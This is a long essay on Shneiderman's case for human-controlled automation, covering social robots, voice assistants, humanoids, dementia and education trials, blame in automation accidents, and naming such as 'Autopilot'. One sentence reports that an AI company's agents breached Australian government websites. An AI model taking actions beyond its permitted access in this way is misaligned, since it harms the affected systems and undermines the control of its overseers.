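| Kuri | A small home robot with blinking eyes, from a Bosch start-up | Bosch ended the project in 2018 and refunded buyers' deposits |
| Henn na Hotel | A Japanese hotel that opened in 2015 with robot staff | By early 2019 it had retired more than half of its 243 robots |
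| Pepper | A child-sized humanoid for shops and homes, from SoftBank | SoftBank paused production in 2020 |
| Roomba | A robot vacuum cleaner, on sale since 2002 | Still on sale, but its maker went bankrupt in December 2025 |

Each room at the hotel had a doll-like assistant that mistook loud snoring for a request and woke guests to ask them to repeat it. Human staff had to repair and assist the other robots, so the machines added work. The end of Jibo illustrates the obligations that come with attachment. In 2019 the remaining robots played a message telling owners that the company's servers would soon shut down, and some owners described the loss much as they might have described losing a pet.

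Shneiderman put Pepper's sales at 15,000 units. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had paused production after about 27,000 had been made, because demand did not justify making more. Aldebaran, the French company that developed Pepper, went into liquidation in June 2025, and Maxvision, a Chinese company, bought its main assets the following month.

iRobot, which makes the Roomba, has filed for bankruptcy. Thubron reports in *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy after 35 years* that its shares fell from $133 in 2021 to $1.40 in November 2025. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion, but the deal collapsed in January 2024 after European regulators objected. HotHardware's *iRobot Files For Bankruptcy* (2025) attributes the failure partly to tariffs on goods made in Vietnam and partly to competition from Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs, which often sold better technology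 for less.

Those rivals also make robot vacuums, so iRobot's customers moved to other appliances of the same kind, whereas buyers of Jibo and Kuri had no thriving group of competitors to turn to. The bankruptcy is therefore much stronger evidence against the company than against robot vacuums. Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that had been building Roombas under contract, acquired all of iRobot's shares in January 2026 (iRobot, 2026). In July iRobot launched five new models in the United States, all priced at $1,000 or less. *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026) called them the company's first signs of life there since the bankruptcy filing. In September iRobot added the Roomba Duo, its first robot vacuum made up of two units (iRobot, 2026).

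Even the most successful home robot is far less common than the washing machine. About 80% of households in Europe, Asia and the United States do not yet use a robot vacuum, according to Galaxus' *New owner strengthens iRobot*, a retailer's article based on answers from the company. The top model of July 2026 uses cameras to avoid obstacles. Mortezapour and Vitiello list loss of privacy among the dangers of social robots, and a vacuum with cameras raises the same concern. iRobot set up a separate American subsidiary, with an independent board of US citizens, to protect its customers' data after the sale to Picea.

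The list also omits social products that sold. Sony brought Aibo back in 2018 and sold about 20,000 in Japan in roughly six months, for about the price of a good laptop. The first generation sold about 150,000. These products are toys and companions, which Shneiderman exempts. The HFES reviewer notes that he acknowledges social robots' value as entertainment and possibly as company for older people.

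### Voice assistants

Voice assistants are the most commercially successful products that behave socially, and the hardest to classify as either social robots or active appliances. Amazon said in 2025 that 600 million devices ran its assistant, Alexa, which has a woman's name, a voice and a stock of jokes, but no body beyond a loudspeaker. People use it in much less social ways. Someone who says "play jazz", for example, is operating an appliance by voice. For a 2019 article, *Music, Search, and IoT*, Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues analyzed 193,665 commands given to 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 given to 88 Google Home devices. The most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling things such as lights.

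A humanlike manner can also mislead users. For *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"* (2016), Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of assistants such as Apple's Siri. The users' expectations didn't match what the software could do, and playful features, such as witty replies to silly questions, had widened the gap by suggesting more intelligence than there was. Many users ended up using the assistants only for simple tasks. Language models have since made assistants much better at understanding users, so the gap is probably smaller now, but a newer assistant can still sound more certain or more concerned than its abilities warrant.

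Alisha Pradhan and colleagues lent smart speakers to seven older adults for three weeks and found that the same person might treat the device as company one moment and as a box with information the next. People who wanted companionship were more inclined to see it as human-like. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the evidence from Roomba owners, so whether a machine is a social robot depends partly on the person living with it.

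### Humanoid robots in homes and factories

Humanoids have attracted heavy investment since Shneiderman's book appeared. The usual argument for the human shape is that people have built doors, stairs, shelves and tools to fit human bodies, so a machine of similar size and reach could use them without alterations. This argument is a reply to Mumford, because it treats the human form as the function that the engineer has isolated. It is strongest for buildings that nobody can afford to rebuild and weakest for new factories, where engineers can move the shelves to suit the machine.

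Humanoid robots have so far done only narrow work in factories. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. By the same month, Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers in a warehouse in Georgia. Both figures come from companies that sell the robots, and neither shows whether a conventional robot arm or a wheeled cart would have been cheaper. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2026 that the company's Optimus robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. Although these robots have human-like bodies, they do the bounded, repetitive tasks of appliances, and people don't expect them to hold conversations.

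Manufacturers still ship far fewer humanoid robots than appliances. The research firm Omdia estimated that they shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. IDC, another research firm, counted 20.6 million robot vacuums in 2024, roughly 1,600 times as many.

Home humanoids come closer to what Shneiderman warned about. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a soft, knit-covered robot the height of a person, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. When an owner wants a chore done that NEO has not learned, a 1X employee can operate it remotely through its cameras at a time the owner has approved. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried the robot before the launch, and a person controlled everything she saw it do. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator about ten feet away, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

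When a 1X employee controls NEO remotely, the robot is a tele-bot that looks like a companion. The operator supplies the understanding that the robot appears to have, and in exchange the owner lets a stranger see inside the home. 1X lets owners mark rooms as off limits and says that it can blur people in the video. The arrangement is honest if the owner knows when someone is watching, but nothing about the robot's friendly body reminds a visiting child that someone might be. 1X also needs the recordings to train NEO to act alone, so employees should do less of the work if the training succeeds.

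### What controlled studies found

Sales cannot show whether a product failed because of its social form, its price or its few uses, but experiments can separate these causes better. Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021). Each study compared more and less human-like robots, which differed in appearance, movement, speech or how the experimenters described them. Overall, human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived and reacted to the robots.

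Most of the studies behind the average measured impressions, such as how likable or intelligent a robot seemed. When Roesler and colleagues looked at particular outcomes, they found no positive effect on task performance, perceived safety or empathy. The benefits were consistent only in social interactions. Shneiderman could cite the performance result, which is close to the comparison he accused Nass of omitting, although the lack of a benefit doesn't prove harm. Designers of companion robots could cite the result on social settings.

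PARO has been tested more rigorously than most social robots. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published the largest randomized trial, which included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned whole homes to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. Those in the second spent the same time with a PARO whose electronics were switched off, making it a plush toy. The third group received only its usual care.

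By the tenth week, video recordings showed that residents with the working robot looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the plush toy did. The robot group also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents under usual care. However, the working robot did no better than the toy on mood or agitation, and scores on a standard staff questionnaire about agitated behavior did not differ among the three groups. A companion cost study by Merehau Mervin and colleagues estimated that each one-point reduction in agitation on that questionnaire cost 13.01 Australian dollars with PARO and 12.85 with the toy.

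The trial is unusually informative because the switched-off robot separates the effect of the animal's form from that of its behavior. The movement and sound drew attention, which may be valuable for a person who otherwise sits silent. Much of the remaining benefit may have come from having something soft to hold. Because the switched-off robot was still a seal, the trial cannot show whether a cushion would have worked as well.

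A smaller Norwegian trial had better results. Nina Jøranson and colleagues studied 60 residents of ten nursing homes, some of whom met in groups around PARO for half an hour twice a week over 12 weeks. Three months after the sessions ended, agitation and depression had changed more favorably in these residents than in those who had received usual care. But the comparison group had no gatherings, so the robot may have worked mainly by giving people a reason to sit together and something to talk about. If so, the social benefit came from the other residents and the staff. A designer who accepted this explanation would make a robot for groups and worry less about how well it held a conversation.

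The same caution applies to stronger claims about loneliness. New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given hundreds of older residents a talking tabletop companion called ElliQ, reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. That figure is based on self-reports, with no control group.

Schools provide the other large body of evidence. Mortezapour and Vitiello cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which Wang and colleagues pooled 17 randomized studies and found that educational robots improved learning outcomes by 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.65). The effect on pupils' attitudes toward the subject was larger than the effect on test scores. It was also larger in secondary schools than in primary and preschool classes, the reverse of what one would expect if the charm of a friendly robot explained the gains. "Educational robot" can include kits that pupils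 build and program, so the result is weak evidence that a social form helps.

James Kennedy, Paul Baxter and Tony Belpaeme tested social behavior more directly in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (2015). Some children learned about prime numbers from a robot tutor with a fixed teaching strategy, and others from one that added social behavior adapted to the child. Only the children with the plainer robot learned a significant amount. The extra behavior may have drawn attention away from the numbers. The experiment was small and covered a single lesson, but both robots had the same body, so it tested behavior separately from form.

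The case for social robots is strongest in care for older people, where Shneiderman's usual remedy, human control, may also be hard to apply. Ronald Baecker, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, agrees with its advice against human-like robots but doubts that there will always be time for human control in consequential uses, among which he includes senior care. This doubt matters much more for a machine that lifts a frail woman out of bed than for PARO, which can do hardly any harm if it moves at the wrong moment. The lifting machine needs a reliable grip, a clear way to stop it and someone nearby who can do so. A kind voice might lead her to trust the machine before it had shown that it could hold her.

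## The argument for preferring the human-controlled designs

If a lifting machine drops a patient, somebody has to answer for it, and the machine cannot. This is one of several reasons why Shneiderman prefers the human-controlled design in all four pairs. The HFES reviewer saw a common theme in them, that designers should make people and machines complement each other instead of making machines mimic people. Shneiderman gives his reasons in different places, but together they amount to an argument with four premises:

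1. Only people and organizations can answer for the harm that a machine does.
2. Computers have strengths that people lack, and designers waste those strengths when they make computers copy people.
3. Creativity and discovery belong to people.
4. A machine can do a great deal by itself and still leave people highly in control.

Shneiderman concludes that designers of widely used products should prefer supertools, tele-bots, control centers and active appliances. He adds that appliances have sold better than social robots, and that words such as "teammate" lead designers to imitate people.

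Shneiderman wants people in control because of their responsibility, special strengths and creativity. These reasons would be weaker if human control always came at the expense of automation, so his argument also depends on the claim that a design can have both.

### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

In the book's chapter on teammates, Shneiderman writes that computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally, and that he expects this to remain true in every legal system. He gives examples of people who wanted control because they would bear the responsibility. Astronauts rejected early Mercury capsule designs that had no window, because they might have to fly the re-entry by hand. Neil Armstrong had ample automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge, and Shneiderman denies that the lunar module was Armstrong's partner.

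In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay the customer damages. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry after the company's AI agents had breached government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. These cases support the premise that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, but they don't favor tools over agents, because a company can answer for either. To favor tools, Shneiderman also has to hold that people can answer properly only for what they could have understood and stopped.

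Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame for accidents with automated systems tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish thought a human operator could similarly absorb blame, leaving the technology looking faultless.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer its level from another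 tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems and called for more attention to the design of controls, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident except for human failures.

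Pilots have a clearer formal responsibility than plant operators. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could no longer work, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse, while another pushed it down, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angle the computer treated its reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

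Elish adds that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot gets a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Like Shneiderman, Elish finds it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since nothing else can answer to society in the same way, but she complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. Shneiderman could reply that the control room at Three Mile Island fails his own test of comprehensibility, because the operators could not tell what state the reactor was in. I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows what he can call human control. A person who lacks the information, time or authority to act is not in control, so a company that adds such a person to an automated system gets someone to blame without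 making the system human-controlled.

Careful investigation can shift blame away from the operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicized accidents, before such investigations are done.

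An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and within days television stations were repeating a video of the safety driver looking down before the impact. The local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misrecognized the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software drove. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver, who had been distracted by her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The video accurately showed that she failed to watch the road, but it recorded only her part in the accident. The flight recorders that Shneiderman wants in every robot would therefore need to be accompanied by records of what designers and managers decided.

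Algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization formally reviews a new system before deploying it, are one way to get such records. A correspondent recommended them in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology answering Shneiderman's 2021 essay. The managers who approve the system then have to explain their decision before any accident happens that could be blamed on an operator.

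### Distinctive capabilities and conversation

Shneiderman credits computers with sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, information-rich displays, and powerful effectors, the motors and other parts that let a machine act. One of his examples is the three-dimensional echocardiogram, an ultrasound image of the heart that uses false colors to show the volume of blood flow. It lets clinicians choose treatments with more confidence, and a colleague could hardly convey as much in words. Another is the Bloomberg Terminal, which more than 300,000 users pay $20,000 a year to use. Its windows stay side by side in fixed places, so traders know where to look, and a click in one brings up related information in the others.

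These examples are good evidence against needlessly imitating people, but they don't show that people should be in control. A high-frequency trading program makes full use of a computer's speed without imitating a person, yet no one can intervene in its individual trades. A humanoid robot steered by a remote employee copies the human body and is under human control the whole time. The premise about strengths is therefore relevant to what a machine should look like and how it should communicate, but Shneiderman needs his other premises to settle who should direct it.

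Even on communication, the premise faces an objection that was much weaker when Shneiderman wrote the book. In his 2021 essay he reported that tutoring systems with chatty, humanlike avatars had given way to online courses in which students click through the material at their own pace. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and typed conversation became a normal way to use software. In a 2025 trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a conversational AI tutor, which had no face, as in an active-learning class, and in less time. The trial shows that a design modeled on talking with a tutor can work very well, but not how much the conversation contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the tutor with a good program that didn't converse.

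The objection applies to more than the interface. Developers train language models to predict text that people have written, and the models learned to translate, summarize and program largely through this training. In this case, copying people gave computers abilities that engineers had long struggled to build in other ways.

Shneiderman can still distinguish how a person makes a request from how the machine presents the answer. Suppose a mother wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday after school ends, without changing planes in Madrid. Typing this is easier than using menus, which are unlikely to have an option for the end of the school day. But if 30 flights qualify, a chart of price against arrival time lets her compare them at a glance, whereas she would have to remember them all if a chatbot described them one by one. Visible controls would also give her a better idea than an empty text box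 of what else she could ask for.

Conversation is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that human-like features waste a computer's abilities, but not to the narrower claim that designers who start from a human model may never ask whether a picture or a slider would work better. The rescue team whose software described its video in text messages made this mistake.

### Creativity and discovery

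Shneiderman calls human operators "the creative force" in science and art. He observes that scientific papers "are always authored by people", even when the research depends on powerful computers or the Large Hadron Collider, and that people get the credit for music composed with elaborate software. He also thinks that ordinary users who can fix, personalize and extend a product give its makers ideas for improving it, and that supertools and tele-bots depend on this.

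His statement about papers is no longer literally true. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as discoveries.

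Two episodes involving problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show what can go wrong and right with AI. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this a misrepresentation because the model had found published solutions he had not known about. Weil deleted his post. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. People on Bloom's website had reconstructed what Erdős probably meant by the question and had searched the literature for earlier solutions.

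The model solved problem 728, which refutes the claim that only people can make discoveries. But someone still has to answer for the result. They have to vouch that the proof is sound, that it is new, and that it proves what its title states, and correct it if it doesn't. Lean does part of this work, but it can only check the statement it is given. If the formal statement is slightly weaker than the theorem in the manuscript, Lean will accept the proof even though the manuscript is wrong.

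Checking can easily take longer than discovery. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript that lacked a formal proof, checking a hundred would take about four years. A laboratory that releases hundreds at once leaves most of the checking to other people, who did not ask for it.

Scientific journals have rules that separate being accountable for a paper from making the discovery it reports. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and software cannot be. Under such rules, published papers will continue to have human authors even when a machine found the result. Shneiderman's observation about authorship therefore shows who can answer for a paper, which was already his first premise, but shows little about who made the discovery.

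Shneiderman's own chart offers a better argument for human creativity, because it places piano playing among the activities that people want to master for themselves. A mathematician may want to find a proof for the same reason, even if a machine could find it faster. That reason will hold however much machines improve. But it doesn't apply to a patient waiting for a drug, who cares whether the treatment works and not who thought of it. The argument therefore supports letting people choose how much help they get more than it supports any one design.

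### Control over goals and control over decisions

The other premises rely on Shneiderman's claim that high control and high automation can coexist, and his example of pain relief shows where that claim is ambiguous. Patients recovering from surgery can give themselves painkillers with a device they trigger by hand. In his 2020 draft, Shneiderman describes four versions of this device, one for each corner of his chart.

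| Design | Human control | Automation | Who sets the timing | Who sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple morphine drip | Low | Low | A fixed schedule | A fixed amount |
| Drip guided by sensors | Low | High | The machine | The machine, from the time of day, activity and body signs |
| Hand trigger | High | Low | The patient, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes | The patient, up to a total limit over 1 to 4 hours |
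| Trigger with machine learning | High | High | The patient asks for more | The machine, from data about the patient and the disease |

The design with machine learning is probably the best of the four. It responds to pain, which the sensors cannot measure, and protects the patient from an overdose. Shneiderman also adds explanations for the patient and a hospital control center where staff watch hundreds of the devices. But a patient who switches to it from the simple trigger can no longer choose the dose. Shneiderman still rates human control as high, presumably because the patient decides when to seek relief and the staff have gained some control. The vertical axis therefore combines patients' and staff's control over different things.

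Shneiderman's rejection of a trade-off between automation and human control can be right only if control means something other than the share of decisions a person makes. Suppose giving a dose involves ten decisions. If the machine makes seven, the patient makes three, and each further decision the machine takes over is one the patient loses.

A more promising meaning of control is how far the outcome depends on what the person wants. Someone who heats a room with a wood stove makes every decision about the fire and may still end up with a cold room. With a thermostat, they only choose a temperature, and the heating turns on and off to maintain it. They make fewer decisions but have more control over the temperature, which is what they care about. Shneiderman makes this point in his 2022 article, using programmable thermostats and cruise control as examples.

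Control over a goal can replace control over the decisions if the person can state the whole goal and can tell whether the machine has met it. A target temperature meets both conditions, but many goals do not. A manager might ask software for the five best applicants out of 400. The software must decide what "best" means, and may reject everyone with a gap in their employment. The manager sets the goal and approves the final list, but never sees the 395 people the software rejected. To control the result, she would need a say in the criteria and a way to review the rejections.

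Shneiderman's remedy is to divide a product into tasks. For cars, he would let people choose a route from options the software offers and set a speed for cruise control to maintain. Parking can be highly automated, and in some circumstances so can staying in a lane. When an emergency vehicle is on the road, he wants full human control, because the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. Treating each task separately is much more useful to an engineer than placing the whole car on the two-axis chart as a single dot, though it means the chart describes functions better than products.

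Researchers in education have reached a similar view. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review of software that tracks and supports students, notes that one system can combine different levels of control and automation for different tasks and users. It also finds that "human control" can range from deciding outcomes to only receiving and understanding information. A student who reads a prediction that she will fail has only the second kind of control, which is too weak for Shneiderman's purposes.

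Careful readers can also disagree about where an ordinary product belongs in the framework. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spelling checker low on both control and automation, whereas Shneiderman gives spelling correction as an example of automation that preserves user control. Nobody can settle this disagreement without the measures he left for future research. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes his framework as programmatic and tries to explain the processes by which high control and high automation could fit together.

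Even where they do fit together, a person's involvement may not improve the result. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgments and decisions, though they do better at creating content. A much-cited 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that the combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but that adding a person made the results worse on average when the AI was more accurate.

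Shneiderman could answer that many such experiments only show people a recommendation to accept or reject, which is a poor example of a supertool. The answer is fair, but it depends on designers producing better tools. Until they do, the case for human control over decisions that a machine makes more accurately has to rest on responsibility, and those who insist on control have to accept some additional errors.

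### A ban or a default

Shneiderman sometimes sounds as though he wants to rule out autonomous designs. In his 2021 essay he called it dangerous to start from a vision of machine autonomy, and wrote that "no weapons systems should be fully autonomous." John Markoff's profile presented him as a scientist who thinks the quest for fully automated robots is misguided and perhaps dangerous. But Shneiderman told the University of Maryland that he was an advocate of human-computer interaction and visualization, not a critic of AI, and that he preferred to take positive positions.

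Shneiderman's design advice is a default with exceptions. In the 2020 draft, he writes that high control with high automation is "often, but not always" the goal, and Xu interprets his advice the same way. Shneiderman exempts airbags and similar devices, and his combined designs borrow from the teammate model. He also thinks users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, since his objection is to designers who take the word as a plan.

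Defensive weapons are the hardest exception to classify. In 2020 Shneiderman listed them with airbags, among systems that act too quickly for people to intervene. A year later he wrote that no weapon should be fully autonomous, however strong the case for autonomy in defense. The two statements are consistent if human control can include earlier decisions, such as where officers station a missile battery and when they switch it on. But then a ban on fully autonomous weapons would exclude very few, because someone decides to deploy almost every weapon.

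Making human control the default puts the burden of proof on designers who want less of it. They have to show either that there is no time for human control or that engineers understand the task well enough to automate it safely. Shneiderman expects designers to succeed at this more often as their products mature. Early automatic transmissions, for example, performed poorly, and engineers needed decades to make them better than most drivers at changing gear. Drivers can still take over on steep hills or icy roads.

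He allows exceptions that restrict people, too. Some cars will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. He is less sure whether cars should be capped at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. The cap would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent taking an injured child to the hospital. He leaves the question open, and a preference for human control does not settle it, because the people the cap would save have no control over the speeding driver.

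Part of his preference rests on human agency rather than safety. In the 2021 essay he criticized the idea of a home robot that clears the dinner table for an older person, arguing that it would erode her agency. He suggested small dishwashers built into the table or beside it, so that she could slide in the plates herself. This would suit someone who can manage the plates and likes to be useful. But the robot might give more independence to a woman whose hands shake too much to hold a cup, because she would no longer have to wait for a visitor to clear up. If her agency is what matters, she should get to choose between the robot and the dishwasher.

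## Whether the chosen metaphor changes designs and behavior

Shneiderman believes that the metaphor a designer starts from helps determine whether the robot or the dishwasher gets built. Two related claims are that a metaphor changes what users expect of a product and that it changes how well they work with it. Each of the three could be true without the others. If a company renames a finished app from "assistant" to "toolbox", the new name can't affect the original design, but it may still change how carefully people check the app's answers.

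Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" only when designers start from it. In his 2020 draft, he predicted that designers who gave up the idea would be more likely to develop technology that dramatically improves human performance. Because his main claim is about designers, an experiment that changes only what users read can't test it, but it can show whether he is right not to worry much about what users call their machines.

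### What designers build

Shneiderman supports the claim about designers with examples, such as the rescue team whose software described its video in text messages. He also quotes a finding that researchers in human-robot interaction have "rarely conceptualized robots as tools or infrastructure" and have mostly thought of them as peers, communication partners or teammates.

These examples don't show whether the metaphor shaped the design or the design shaped the choice of metaphor. The rescue team may have wanted to work on language software from the start and found a metaphor to match. A teammate metaphor also doesn't always lead to a humanlike design. Johnson and colleagues began with the idea of an interdependent teammate and produced a table of what a person and a computer need from each other, which requires no face or voice.

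The weaker claim that metaphors influence the questions researchers ask has better support. McCarthy lists questions that came from thinking of machines as teammates, including how team members signal their intentions and whether their dependence on one another can change over time. Someone who thought of the machine as a hammer would be unlikely to ask either. But two groups of engineers could start with different questions and still build similar machines.

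A direct test would assign metaphors to designers at random. Forty teams could receive the same task, to help an operator find survivors through a robot's camera, with half asked to design a teammate and half a tele-bot. To test whether the metaphor changed the designs, judges who did not know the assignments could count the human-like features in each prototype. Operators could then search the same building with the prototypes, and their search times would show whether the design differences affected performance. Shneiderman argues from examples instead, so his claim about designers remains a plausible hypothesis.

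### What users expect

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of metaphors on users more directly in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, giving people different metaphors for the same system. Their 140 participants planned a vacation from Montreal by typing messages to what they thought was a chatbot. Five customer-support workers wrote the replies, using a fixed database of hotels and flights.

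Depending on their group, participants read that the bot was modeled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no metaphor. In a separate survey, people had rated the toddler and the teenager as low in competence and the executive and the professional as high. The support workers did not know which metaphor a participant had seen. The last row of the table comes from another experiment, in which 80 people read a metaphor but did not use the bot.

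| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | High-competence metaphors | Low-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after the chat | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |
| Interest in trying it, without a chat | 2.95 | 1.50 |

A competent-sounding metaphor made people more willing to try the bot but less willing to keep using it. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which people judge a system partly by the gap between what they expected and what they got. The kinds of words in the chats did not differ significantly between groups, so the metaphors seem to have changed people's judgment of the service more than the service itself. Participants who read a warm metaphor, such as the toddler or the professional, chatted about four minutes longer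 and were more willing to cooperate with the bot, but they were no more likely to want to keep using it.

In a further study with 120 people, the benefit of low expectations came almost entirely from the toddler metaphor. Participants rated their intention to keep using the "toddler" at 4.42 and the "trained professional" at 3.35. The metaphors in between, such as a middle schooler and a recent graduate, did not differ significantly from the professional. Companies probably would not want to describe their travel software as a toddler, so this result has limited practical use.

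All of these metaphors describe people, so the experiments compare expectations of competence, not teammates with tools. The results fit Groom and Nass's prediction that people will react badly when a robot teammate disappoints them. However, calling a product a "supertool" also raises expectations and might lead to the same disappointment. Khadpe and colleagues did not compare the quality of the vacations people chose, so their results concern opinions, not performance.

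Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a human metaphor with mechanical ones in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none of them AI specialists, to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

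The participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The tool and machine videos did not change these ratings, although they affected people's trust in the models' answers and their general feelings about the models. Chen and colleagues got the same result about mental capacities from 604 participants nine months later. These findings support Shneiderman's worry about human metaphors, but they also suggest that the word "tool" does little to weaken people's existing belief that a machine has a mind.

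Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* that human-like descriptions had no overall effect on which products people chose. They wrote pitches for 16 fictional products, such as tutoring apps, drones and online health diagnoses, and arranged the products in eight pairs. In each pair, they described one product in human terms and the other in plain ones, switching the two at random. Across two studies, 954 participants said which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better results, or both.

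The average combines results that varied with the wording and the type of product. Inie and colleagues distinguished four kinds of human-like wording, which described a product as thinking, as acting independently, as communicating, or in biological terms such as "neurons". In their first study, people choosing a product for themselves picked the one described as thinking in 363 of 642 choices (57%). Products described as acting independently had no such advantage. When participants explained their choices, they mentioned the stakes involved or a preference for human help. The products did not exist, so the answers show only what attracts people in an advertisement.

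The designer's choice of metaphor may also matter less because people bring their own. McCarthy advises designers to assume that users will see intelligent machines as teammates whatever metaphor the designers adopt. He cites research that found that how readily a person attributes human qualities to things is fairly stable, so the same label may strongly influence one customer and barely affect another.

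### The name "Autopilot"

Mistaken expectations do more harm in a car than in a travel chatbot. Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" for a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed while the driver watches the road. The word comes from aviation and does not suggest a person, so a name can exaggerate a machine's abilities without making it seem human. In his 2020 draft, Shneiderman wrote that the name suggests more capability than the system has and can make drivers less vigilant. He also blamed the designers for letting drivers ignore warnings to pay attention.

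The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American car insurers fund, studied what such names suggest by themselves. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems then on sale, all of which required an attentive driver (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). IIHS told the drivers the names but not the car brands or anything else about the systems, and asked each driver about two names chosen at random.

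Of the drivers asked about the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while the figure for each of the other four names was 33% or less. Drivers were also more likely to think Autopilot made it safe to read a book, send texts or look at the scenery. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. This is fair, because owners can correct a first impression using the manual, the car's warnings and their own experience. But someone who borrows or rents a Tesla may know little more than the name.

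*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later IIHS survey of how owners used their systems. Users of Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise were more likely than users of Nissan's ProPILOT to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise users were also the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe became safe when the system was on.

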